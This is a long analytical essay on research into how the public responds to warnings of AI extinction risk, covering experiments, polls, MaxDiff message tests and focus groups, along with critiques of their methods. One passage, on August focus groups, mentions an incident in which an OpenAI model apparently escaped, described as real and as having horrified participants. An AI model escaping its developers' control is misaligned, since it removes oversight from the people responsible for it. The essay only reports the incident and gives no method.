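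People who felt more afraid were also more in favour of regulation. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but its readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work, which apparently made up for the difference. Hope itself didn't seem to explain the article's results. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development was highest among readers of the fearful article. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support the pause, while those who felt more hopeful were less likely to.

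These explanations are less certain than the comparisons between articles, because people were randomly assigned an article but their feelings about it were not random. Someone who already favoured strict rules may have been more easily frightened. There was also only one article of each kind, so, as a reader of the results pointed out, one could have done better because of some feature other than emotion. The student warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

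Still, it directly tests the common worry that alarming messages backfire. People found the most alarming article less credible, yet it raised both their estimate of the danger and their support for regulation. An advocate who wants a pause might reasonably choose an alarming tone, while one who wants a regulator would do better to explain what the regulator could achieve.

### Articles about everyday benefits and risks

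Warnings about AI can change opinions without mentioning catastrophe. In May 2024, researchers showed American adults a short definition of AI. One group also read a mock news article on AI's benefits (426 words), another read one on its risks (405 words), and a third read only the definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, such as health care, jobs, public safety and education. The article on risks described students no longer learning to write, unfeeling robots doing harm, and surveillance spreading.

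| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Thinking that the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Supporting further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Thinking that federal regulation is important | no significant change | +0.21 |
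| Wanting scientists to understand future problems before releasing more AI | no significant change | +0.31 |

The published text gives identical figures for the second and third outcomes, which may be a mistake. The article on risks changed opinions at least twice as much as the one on benefits, and it changed views of AI much more than support for regulation. It also lowered people's trust in science to solve problems by 0.22 points, a side effect that few advocates would want.

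The effects may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't apply this rule to the control group, which had no article. This left 829 and 877 people in the article groups and 1,330 in the control group. The article groups may therefore contain more patient readers, and the results provide little evidence about people who only skim.

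An earlier experiment used much shorter texts and had much smaller effects, which suggests that a passing mention of the end of humanity does little to change opinion. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some people read one sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

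### Early tests without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make existential risks better known, ran the first tests of real media coverage. It asked people for their views, showed them a news article or video about AI, and asked again. According to its *Paper Summary*, 500 American and Dutch adults raised their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

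That round took place in December 2022. A second, in April 2023, tested seven new items on 350 Americans. According to a summary on the EA Forum, every item raised both the estimates and people's concern. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The biggest rise followed an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety theorist, who argued for shutting down advanced AI development. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

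There was no control group, so nobody knows how much these answers would have changed without the coverage. People who answer a question, watch a video on the subject and then answer the question again can easily guess what result the researcher hopes for. One of the Observatory's measures was the share of people who ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction the second time, or named it only then. The Observatory didn't subtract those who ranked AI lower, so careless answers could only raise the figure.

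The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets were more persuasive, because the item from *The Economist* raised this measure of awareness for 52% of its viewers and the one from Fox News for about 30%. But each item had 50 viewers, so the margin of error on that gap is about 19 points. The items also had different speakers, lengths and arguments, so the data are consistent with the idea that trust matters but don't test it well.

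Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short explanations of the danger from AI, and 79% said afterwards that it had made them more concerned. Asking people how they have changed gives weaker evidence than measuring their concern before and after, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and relatives. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average scores, but the differences between the four texts could be due to chance. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a much bigger before-and-after study, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story.

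### The talk at Harvard

The most recent before-and-after study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), compares the answers people gave on their phones before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

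About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. 61% of respondents didn't change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

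The change depended on how much people said they had already known about the arguments:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People's confidence in their estimates also rose by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

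Even without a control group, the study shows that something about the event made these people give higher answers. If the changes were random, about as many people would have gone down as up, and a split of 29 to 6 would be extremely rare. Outside news is an unlikely cause because only about an hour passed between the surveys. This is a much stronger basis for a causal claim than comparing opinions of effective altruism from before and after FTX collapsed.

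The study can't show which part of the event mattered, or whether people changed their minds. Some may have given a higher number out of politeness after an hour with a speaker who thinks everyone may die. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. The study also can't show how the talk would affect the public, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and half of them already put the danger at 40–60% or higher. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. People who took only one of the event's surveys may also have reacted differently.

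The pattern by familiarity is plausible, since people who have already heard an argument have less to learn from it. But the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone Soares had just persuaded might decide that they had known very little beforehand. The fall among the experts comes from two people.

If warnings change the views of people new to the topic most, the Existential Risk Observatory's early results may overstate the effect the same videos would have now. In December 2022, only 7% of its American respondents named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the latest figure, though the organisation calls its method rough.

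### Beliefs, policies and actions

The experiments differ most in what they compare a warning with, and least in how long they follow people:

| Experiment | Comparison | Main results reported | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Random groups, one with no headlines | Beliefs about AI's risks | Same session |
| Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles | Random groups, one with no article | Beliefs, policy support, intentions | Same session |
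| Articles on benefits or risks | Random groups, one with only a definition | Beliefs, policy support | Same session |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Same people beforehand | Beliefs, concern | Same session |
| Wilson | Random texts, none without a warning | People's own account of how they changed | Same session |
| Kestin and Soares | Same people beforehand | Beliefs, agreement that the risk should be a priority | Same evening |

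Comparing randomly assigned groups is better than comparing people's answers before and after a warning, but if the control group reads nothing, any difference could come from the warning or simply from having just thought about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a design that addresses this problem, in which AI experts read either one of three famous warnings or a *WIRED* article about AI that never mentions existential risk.

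Nobody knows how long the effects last. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that holds for Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, their effect of a quarter of a point would shrink to an eighth. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, plus extra to make up for those who don't return for a second survey, which helps to explain why nobody has run one.

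Outside experiments, people hear both warnings and counterarguments. The Harvard event was more realistic in this respect than the headline and article studies because it included Kestin's counterarguments, while each participant in those studies saw only one point of view. Counterarguments might cancel the effect of a warning, or the warning might make people resistant to them.

The evidence is weakest on whether warnings change what people do. In the study of fearful and hopeful articles, readers of both were slightly more inclined to look for more information and to talk about AI risk in the following six months, but nobody checked whether they did. Hoes and Gilardi offered participants a petition, but their article gives no results for it. The findings on belief may be a poor guide to action, because in experiments where chatbots tried to persuade people, the chatbots' effects on attitudes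 were not correlated with their effects on behaviour such as signing a petition.

None of these studies attributed a warning to an effective altruist. In a separate experiment on AI's environmental impact, it made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but both are less controversial messengers than an effective altruist.

### Whether warnings of extinction backfire

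A warning backfires if it leaves people less worried, or less willing to support action, than they would have been without it. That is different from having a small effect, or a smaller effect than another message. Critics of extinction warnings often switch between these claims.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about existential risk won't build the public movement needed for strong AI policy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, summarises the paper's three reasons. People push away thoughts of their own death. They expect change to be gradual, so they discount the idea that AI could escape control within months. And a story in which everybody dies has nobody to rescue, so people feel powerless.

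On average, people didn't dismiss the warning, contrary to what the first two reasons predict. Existential-risk headlines raised the perceived danger in two of Hoes and Gilardi's studies, and the most frightening of the Oxford articles raised it more than the gentler ones did. People may well resist the thought of extinction, but not strongly enough to reverse the warning's effect, at least for the first few minutes.

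Averages can hide a minority who react badly. Suppose that nine readers in ten raise their rating by 0.4 points and the tenth, annoyed by the alarmism, lowers it by a full point. The average change is

0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.26,

which is about what Hoes and Gilardi found. An advocate could accept that trade with the general public, but perhaps not if the annoyed tenth included most members of a committee drafting a law.

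The essay also cites Seismic Foundation surveys in which public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, a period when talk of existential risk increased. These opposite trends don't show that one caused the other. Over a partly overlapping period, the Observatory found that more and more Americans named AI as a likely cause of extinction.

The third reason, powerlessness, is harder to dismiss, because someone can believe a warning completely and still see no point in acting on it. Experiments that measure only belief can't detect this. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial that looked at action directly. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* describes the plan to show different people different harms from AI and see who would sign a petition or join a campaign. According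 to the essay, extinction ranked last among the harms for making people willing to act. That is a good reason to doubt that extinction is the best message for recruiting campaigners, but it isn't evidence of backfire, because a message can rank last and still make people more willing to act than no message at all.

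## Campaign tests that set extinction against jobs, children and other concerns

Extinction came last in the two published tests that compared it with other harms as a reason to act. The tests show that other messages appeal to more people, but they give little reason to think that the word carries a stigma or that the warning has no effect. A warning can make people more worried about AI and still be a poor choice for a campaign, because people give campaigns little attention and a different message might make better use of it.

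### How MaxDiff works

The American test comes from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risk. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 with the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, and published the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The researchers wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

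They used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), which ranks messages by repeatedly asking people to pick the best and the worst of a small set. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random. A respondent therefore saw each message about

15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3 times.

MaxDiff makes respondents choose between messages. Someone who picks A as the best of four messages and D as the worst has ranked A above the other three, and B and C above D. That one answer settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. An ordinary rating question would reveal less, because many people rate every serious warning highly and some people rate more harshly than others.

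The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown.

With 1,063 respondents, each message appeared about 3,540 times. If people picked a message as best 1,240 times and as worst 620 times, it would score (1,240 − 620) / 3,540, or about +0.18. A message picked equally often as best and as worst would score zero. A theme's score is the average of its three messages' scores.

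Respondents choose exactly one best and one worst message in every question, so the 18 scores must average about zero. Some scores would be positive and others negative whether people found all 18 messages stirring or all 18 dull.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

| Theme | Overall result | Who responded more than others |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its messages | People aged 65 and over; women |
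| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters; the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often worst than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and fourth among the youngest adults. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

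The better result among young adults may not mean much either. If they made up about 12% of the sample, as they do of American adults, there were only about 125 of them. The margin of error on the difference between two themes would then be at least 0.05 on the scale above, enough to move a theme a place or two in the ranking if the scores were close. Comparing the rankings of many groups is also likely to turn up a few that look unusual by chance.

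For the sample as a whole, sampling error is a small problem. The larger one is that three messages stand for each theme. Suppose that messages on one theme typically differ from one another by 0.15 points (one standard deviation). The margin of error on the average of three such messages is

1.96 × 0.15 / √3 ≈ 0.17,

more than ten times the margin that comes from having only 1,063 respondents. Surveying 10,000 people wouldn't reduce it. The researchers would have to write more messages.

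A single message can greatly affect a theme's average. In one of the three mental health messages, a speaker described an AI that had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. People disliked this message so much that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been zero, in the middle of the table. A clumsy message could have lowered the extinction theme's average in the same way, and a better one might have raised the theme from the bottom of the table.

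Seismic's researchers say, in effect, that a message's theme mattered more than its style. Messages about jobs and children did well whether they stated a risk, appealed to what other people think or told a story. This makes it less likely that the top two themes did best because of lucky wording. It is weaker evidence about whether three other messages on existential risk would also have come last.

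### What last place means

The researchers conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". MaxDiff can't establish that, because it doesn't measure what people would do if they saw no message. In a hypothetical petition campaign, a message about jobs might increase signatures by 12% and one about extinction by 6%, or the jobs message might increase them by 4% and the extinction message reduce them by 2%. People choosing between the messages could give the same answers in both cases, although the extinction message helps the campaign in the first and hurts it in the second.

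Market researchers have a simple remedy called anchored MaxDiff. After some of the questions, they ask whether all, some or none of the four messages would make the respondent act. The answers set a zero point between messages that would make people act and those that wouldn't.

When people judge dangers one at a time, they can rate catastrophic and more familiar harms almost equally. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked American voters whether companies should face major fines in five situations. Seventy percent said yes for an AI that convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 69% for one that went rogue and shut down a power plant, 70% for one that gave instructions to a terrorist, 58% for one that made a major error in a legal case and 43% for one that gave wrong study help. Voters could support fines in every case, so they didn't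 have to choose between the teenager's death and the rogue AI. A power failure is far short of extinction, but the scenario does involve a system out of control.

Recent polls also find considerable concern about the most severe AI risks. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 84% of 1,007 likely voters polled in June 2026 said Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late September poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. In the same month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival.

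The Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI rules, and Bryson Gillette, the communications firm behind the September poll, have something to gain from the attention. The 84% also comes from an agree-or-disagree question, a format that tends to encourage agreement. But even if the true figures were 20 points lower, it would be hard to say that most people are indifferent to the subject.

The average score also doesn't show how strongly people feel. A message scores zero whether 30% of people pick it as best and 30% as worst, or only 5% pick it as each. A campaign looking for a few thousand activists would probably prefer the first result, since the people who dislike the message were never going to join, while a candidate who needs half the electorate would prefer the second. To advise either one, researchers would have to report the best and worst choices separately.

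The warning about weapons of mass destruction was one of the better performers, coming third, ahead of inequality and mental health. Helping someone build such a weapon is among the main ways AI could kill very large numbers of people. Seismic's researchers suspect that international tensions raised the score, as the survey took place a few days before *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, came out on Netflix. Still, the result suggests that warnings of a catastrophe with a recognisable cause appeal to people more than warnings about the end of humanity in general. This is the closest the test came to comparing "catastrophe" with "extinction", though the messages differed in much more than those words.

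### From choosing a message to acting on it

People may not know what would make them act. Participants in Seismic's own focus groups cared a lot about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw their own employment as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or otherwise protect themselves. Someone like that could honestly pick a jobs message as the most compelling whenever one appeared and never write to a politician about it.

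Social Change Lab's British trial comes closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and that the researchers combined measures of their willingness to act into an index. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

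The low score is stronger evidence than Seismic's ranking because the trial randomly assigned what people read. But a score of 14 out of 100 doesn't mean that extinction persuaded 14% of people, or a seventh as many as environmental harms did. An index can exaggerate small differences, so if 30% of those who read about the environment signed the petition and 23% of those who read about extinction did, it could put the environment at the top and extinction near the bottom. The signing rate for each harm would be easier to interpret.

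The original plan on Manifund lists eight versions of the text. If the final trial kept all eight and divided people equally, each group had about 430 members, and the trial could reliably detect a difference in signing rates between two groups only if it was about eight percentage points or more. That would be enough to distinguish a good message from a bad one, but it would be hard to rank those in the middle.

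The two tests gave similar results for extinction but for little else. Jobs won in Seismic's American test but scored only 58 in Britain, where the winner was data centres and water bills, a harm Seismic had not tested. Rankings depend on which messages are compared, so jobs might have come second in America too if Seismic's 18 messages had included that harm. Children did very well in Seismic's test, while relationships, an overlapping theme, did rather badly in Britain.

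The same essay supports its case with events outside surveys. About 300 people came to the biggest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest in London. The data centre's opponents also had a specific site, a planning decision to influence and a good chance of winning. Extinction may mobilise few people partly because campaigners seldom attach it to a decision that a local audience can influence. Researchers could test this by pairing the same extinction warning with either a general appeal or a named bill that is about to come to a vote.

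Social Change Lab studies protest movements and sought $52,750 from donors for the research. It has a professional interest in showing that messages can mobilise people, but no obvious stake in which harm scores highest. Seismic and its partners worry about catastrophic risk themselves, so the low score counted against the message that had moved them to act. But Seismic and Blue State also run campaigns, and the result supports the kind the paper argues for, which focuses on everyday harms.

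For someone worried about extinction, that approach is the best choice only if enough of the support for the most popular warning carries over to rules that address extreme risks, which neither test examined. Pressure over chatbots and suicide might produce compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that it might stop at age limits for chatbots. In an invented example, if a message about children recruits three times as many people as one about extinction, but only a fifth of the resulting pressure goes towards rules that address extreme risks, it contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times as much pressure for those rules as a message whose supporters all demand them. The real numbers could favour either message.

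### Why extinction might do badly

Seismic's researchers blame the low score on people's resistance to thinking about their own death (terror management theory) and their poor grasp of exponential growth. They add that people engage more with information they can relate to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and that nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Other research supports all three tendencies in general. The paper describes applying them to warnings about AI as "inferential", since no direct experimental evidence exists. The message test came afterwards as validation, but a theme can rank last for many reasons, and parts of the result fit the explanations poorly.

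If reminders of death were the main problem, weapons of mass destruction should also have done badly as a subject, but they beat inequality, which needn't involve death. In focus groups, the participants who talked about children kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and those deaths drew people in. People may push away only the thought of their own death, but the test didn't separate that from the thought of other people's deaths.

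The test provides no evidence about exponential growth, because the researchers didn't compare a fast scenario with a slow one. Jobs came first even though many forecasts of mass unemployment also depend on AI improving very rapidly.

Personal relevance explains the two winning themes best, but it doesn't explain who liked them. People aged 65 and over, most of whom are retired, were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the children theme second. The researchers suggest that older people are thinking of their children and grandchildren, which is plausible. But if personal relevance includes relatives' worries and strangers' children, it is hard to say what it excludes. Mental health and inequality also affect people's daily lives, yet both scored below zero.

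A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is less likely. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, participants rated AI's immediate harms as more probable than existential ones, whatever they had read. Someone who believes AI will probably put people out of work and probably won't kill everyone has a good reason to act on jobs first, even if they don't fear death and have no trouble understanding exponentials. Researchers could check this by asking respondents how likely each danger is. If extinction still ranked last among people who considered it as likely as mass unemployment, a psychological barrier would be a better explanation.

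The paper also argues that three years of prominent warnings haven't produced a mass movement, and that Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed rare while searches for "AI suicide" jumped after the news of Raine's death. But a death is a specific news event that people can look up, and people who worry about extinction may search for something else. The paper describes concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60% across various polls, including Seismic's own. That is hard to reconcile with a claim made in the paper's support by the essay on extinction as a first sentence, which attributes to Seismic a steep fall in that concern. Differences in the questions asked probably explain the apparent fall.

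### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Campaigners often try to make extinction believable by pointing out that the people building AI have warned of it. Engagious found in its July 2026 focus groups that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals much more than conservatives.

The August script instead described the OpenAI model's escape, known as the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risks plausible. Before the first round, the researchers had expected that starting with familiar problems would earn enough trust to bring up catastrophic risks. It didn't, and they concluded that people also needed an example of something that had already happened.

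The August script changed in other ways. It said openly that the danger sounded like science fiction, after which participants began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The new claim scored much better, particularly with liberals. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive to the part about catastrophe.

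The groups must also have been small. If each round had ten conservative men, ten conservative women and as many liberals, 20 conservatives heard the executives' warnings and another 20 heard about the incident. A percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points. Engagious published no dial scores or group sizes, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was. It doesn't name a client either. It developed a script that argues for safety rules and also tested an opposing "techno-optimistic" script, which it found full of weak arguments. Whoever paid for the research presumably wanted the safety script to win.

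Participants in the July focus groups supported all six policies on offer whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, a pattern that rankings miss. Across both rounds, the proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China wouldn't restrain itself if America did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. If the wider public responds the same way, campaigners can win support for a safety law without convincing people that AI could cause extinction, though they may need to convince them of that if they want the law treated as urgent.

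### Famous quotations without the names

Researchers would have to show the same words with and without a famous name to find out whether the conservatives distrusted the executives or simply wanted evidence. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, tested only the version without names in its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, published in January 2026. Toscano and Stone took statements on AI from five well-known men, showed them to voters unnamed and in random order, and asked whether they agreed.

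| Source of the statement | What it says about AI | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Its builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% | – |
| Senator Josh Hawley | It works against the working man and empowers a rich elite | 44% | – |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% | 21% |
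| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | It may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% | 31% |

Because respondents saw the statements without names, the results measure how popular the statements are, not whether the Pope is a persuasive messenger. Some statements are also much easier to agree with than others. Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment. Hawley's claim that AI undermines America is much easier to reject, yet 44% accepted it. Andreessen's statement combines several claims, including that AI is not a risk to fear, and a voter who accepts one may reject another.

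None of the five statements warned of extinction, so the test can't show how such a warning would compare with them. The results do suggest that economic and moral criticism of AI is more popular than enthusiasm for it. Telling half of the sample who made each statement would test whether the messenger affects agreement. Catholics might agree more with the Pope's statement if they knew it was his, and Democrats might agree less with Hawley's.

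A separate survey hints at how people would respond to the executives. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* reported that only 26% of Americans trusted government and technology leaders who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses, while 67% distrusted them. When leaders say that AI will raise productivity to everyone's benefit, 36% trusted them and 56% didn't. People might believe the same leaders more when they warn of danger, because a warning seems to go against the leaders' interests, though the reaction of the conservatives in Engagious's groups suggests that this isn't always so. A listener who distrusts Altman may suspect that talk of godlike machines is just more advertising for AI.

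The Institute for Family Studies has an interest in its results, because it has campaigned against preemption, the proposal to stop individual states from regulating AI, and it reports that voters oppose preemption too. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and a few respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Those complaints show that some people who dislike AI felt strongly about it, but they are weak evidence that the wording was neutral.

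The same survey included an experiment in which each person was told one thing about a hypothetical Republican or Democratic candidate in their district. Voters of both parties preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Like Seismic's test, this shows that protecting children is a popular cause. No version of the experiment mentioned catastrophic risk, so it doesn't show what a candidate would gain or lose by warning of extinction.

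### Blue Rose Research and its critics

A March 2026 presentation by Blue Rose Research, which tests political messages, makes the fullest case for talking about AI as an economic threat. Among 6,594 people surveyed on 11 March, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, and 77% that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could appear.

Two of its questions show how much mentioning AI can change an answer. When asked whether they were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, 52% of respondents said yes. When the question included the words "because of artificial intelligence", 56% did. As in YouGov's polls on AI and "a technology", more people reported the narrower concern. A four-point difference is unlikely to be chance in a sample of this size.

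Within days, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of new technology, attacked the presentation in *Polling as Propaganda*, calling it a Democratic messaging document. The last slide largely confirms this. It combines experiments on more than 1,000 videos and scores each by how much it increased support for Democrats. Populist messages about AI did better than messages on other topics. The example script says that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and offers guaranteed work, health care and housing at the expense of those who profit.

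Several of ITIF's objections are sound. One question asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits technology companies' profits, and helping the companies innovate, even if they profit while eliminating jobs. The first option won by 58% to 20%, but respondents had no option to help workers without limiting profits, or to encourage innovation that creates jobs. The 75% forecast is also far above mainstream estimates. Testing a video that relies on it shows how well an extreme claim works, and an honest campaigner couldn't use the result.

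Other objections are weaker. ITIF says the poll primed people by first describing the economy as rigged. That description introduces the slides, but this doesn't mean respondents read it before answering, and the question about a rigged system came from a different survey in December 2025. ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of hiding a balanced finding, that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's development and 41% pessimistic. But ITIF is selective too, because it omits another question on the same slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic.

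Eschaton's *the message factory* (2025) quotes critics of the firm Blue Rose who say it doesn't share its methods and who wonder what kind of person joins its web panels. A political scientist joked that people who take surveys for consumer rewards were running the Democratic Party. Random assignment can still compare two videos fairly within such a panel, but a different video may win among people who would never sign up.

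A larger problem for anyone choosing between warnings about extinction and warnings about jobs is that Blue Rose measured support for Democrats. A video can win votes without making anyone more worried about AI or more willing to campaign for safety rules. The presentation also doesn't report a direct comparison of economic warnings and warnings of extinction. In a January survey of 8,559 people that it does report, 69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. ITIF dismisses that question as science fiction, but the figure is close to the shares worried about wages and industries. This again suggests that the danger from superhuman AI seems much weaker when people have to choose between concerns than when they consider it alone.

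Blue Rose measured salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. AI came 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other over the past year. Campaigners arguably most need to raise that ranking, because most people already support regulation. Support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the AI Policy Institute described it. In Britain, *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, likewise found that people overwhelmingly wanted more active regulation. A message could make people care enough about AI to base their vote on it, but none of these tests measured whether a message moved AI up the list.

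### Outside the survey

All these tests guarantee the messages an audience, whereas most people scroll past them in ordinary life. Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* makes this criticism of political message testing in general, arguing that randomised trials and issue polls can't tell a campaign which messages would get noticed. The objection could favour either side of the argument about AI. Extinction is startling and may catch the attention of people who would ignore another warning about jobs, or they may dismiss it as the plot of a film before hearing the reasons.

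No test from the last months of 2026 appears to compare extinction with other harms, but a large campaign is now warning the public about extinction. In November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute launched an advertisement against building superintelligence, with plans to show it in cinemas and put up posters in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubts that the ad will convince newcomers, because it never defines superintelligence, which some viewers may confuse with the Trump administration's new name for all AI, and gives no reason why the technology would kill anyone. rcc adds that the images persuade people that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Another user thought the ad was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and know the basic idea.

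These complaints are about how one film presented the message, and an advertisement about jobs could have the same faults. The institute could learn more by showing its film in some randomly chosen cities and a film about a concrete incident in others, then counting how many people in each group visit the website and write to their representatives.
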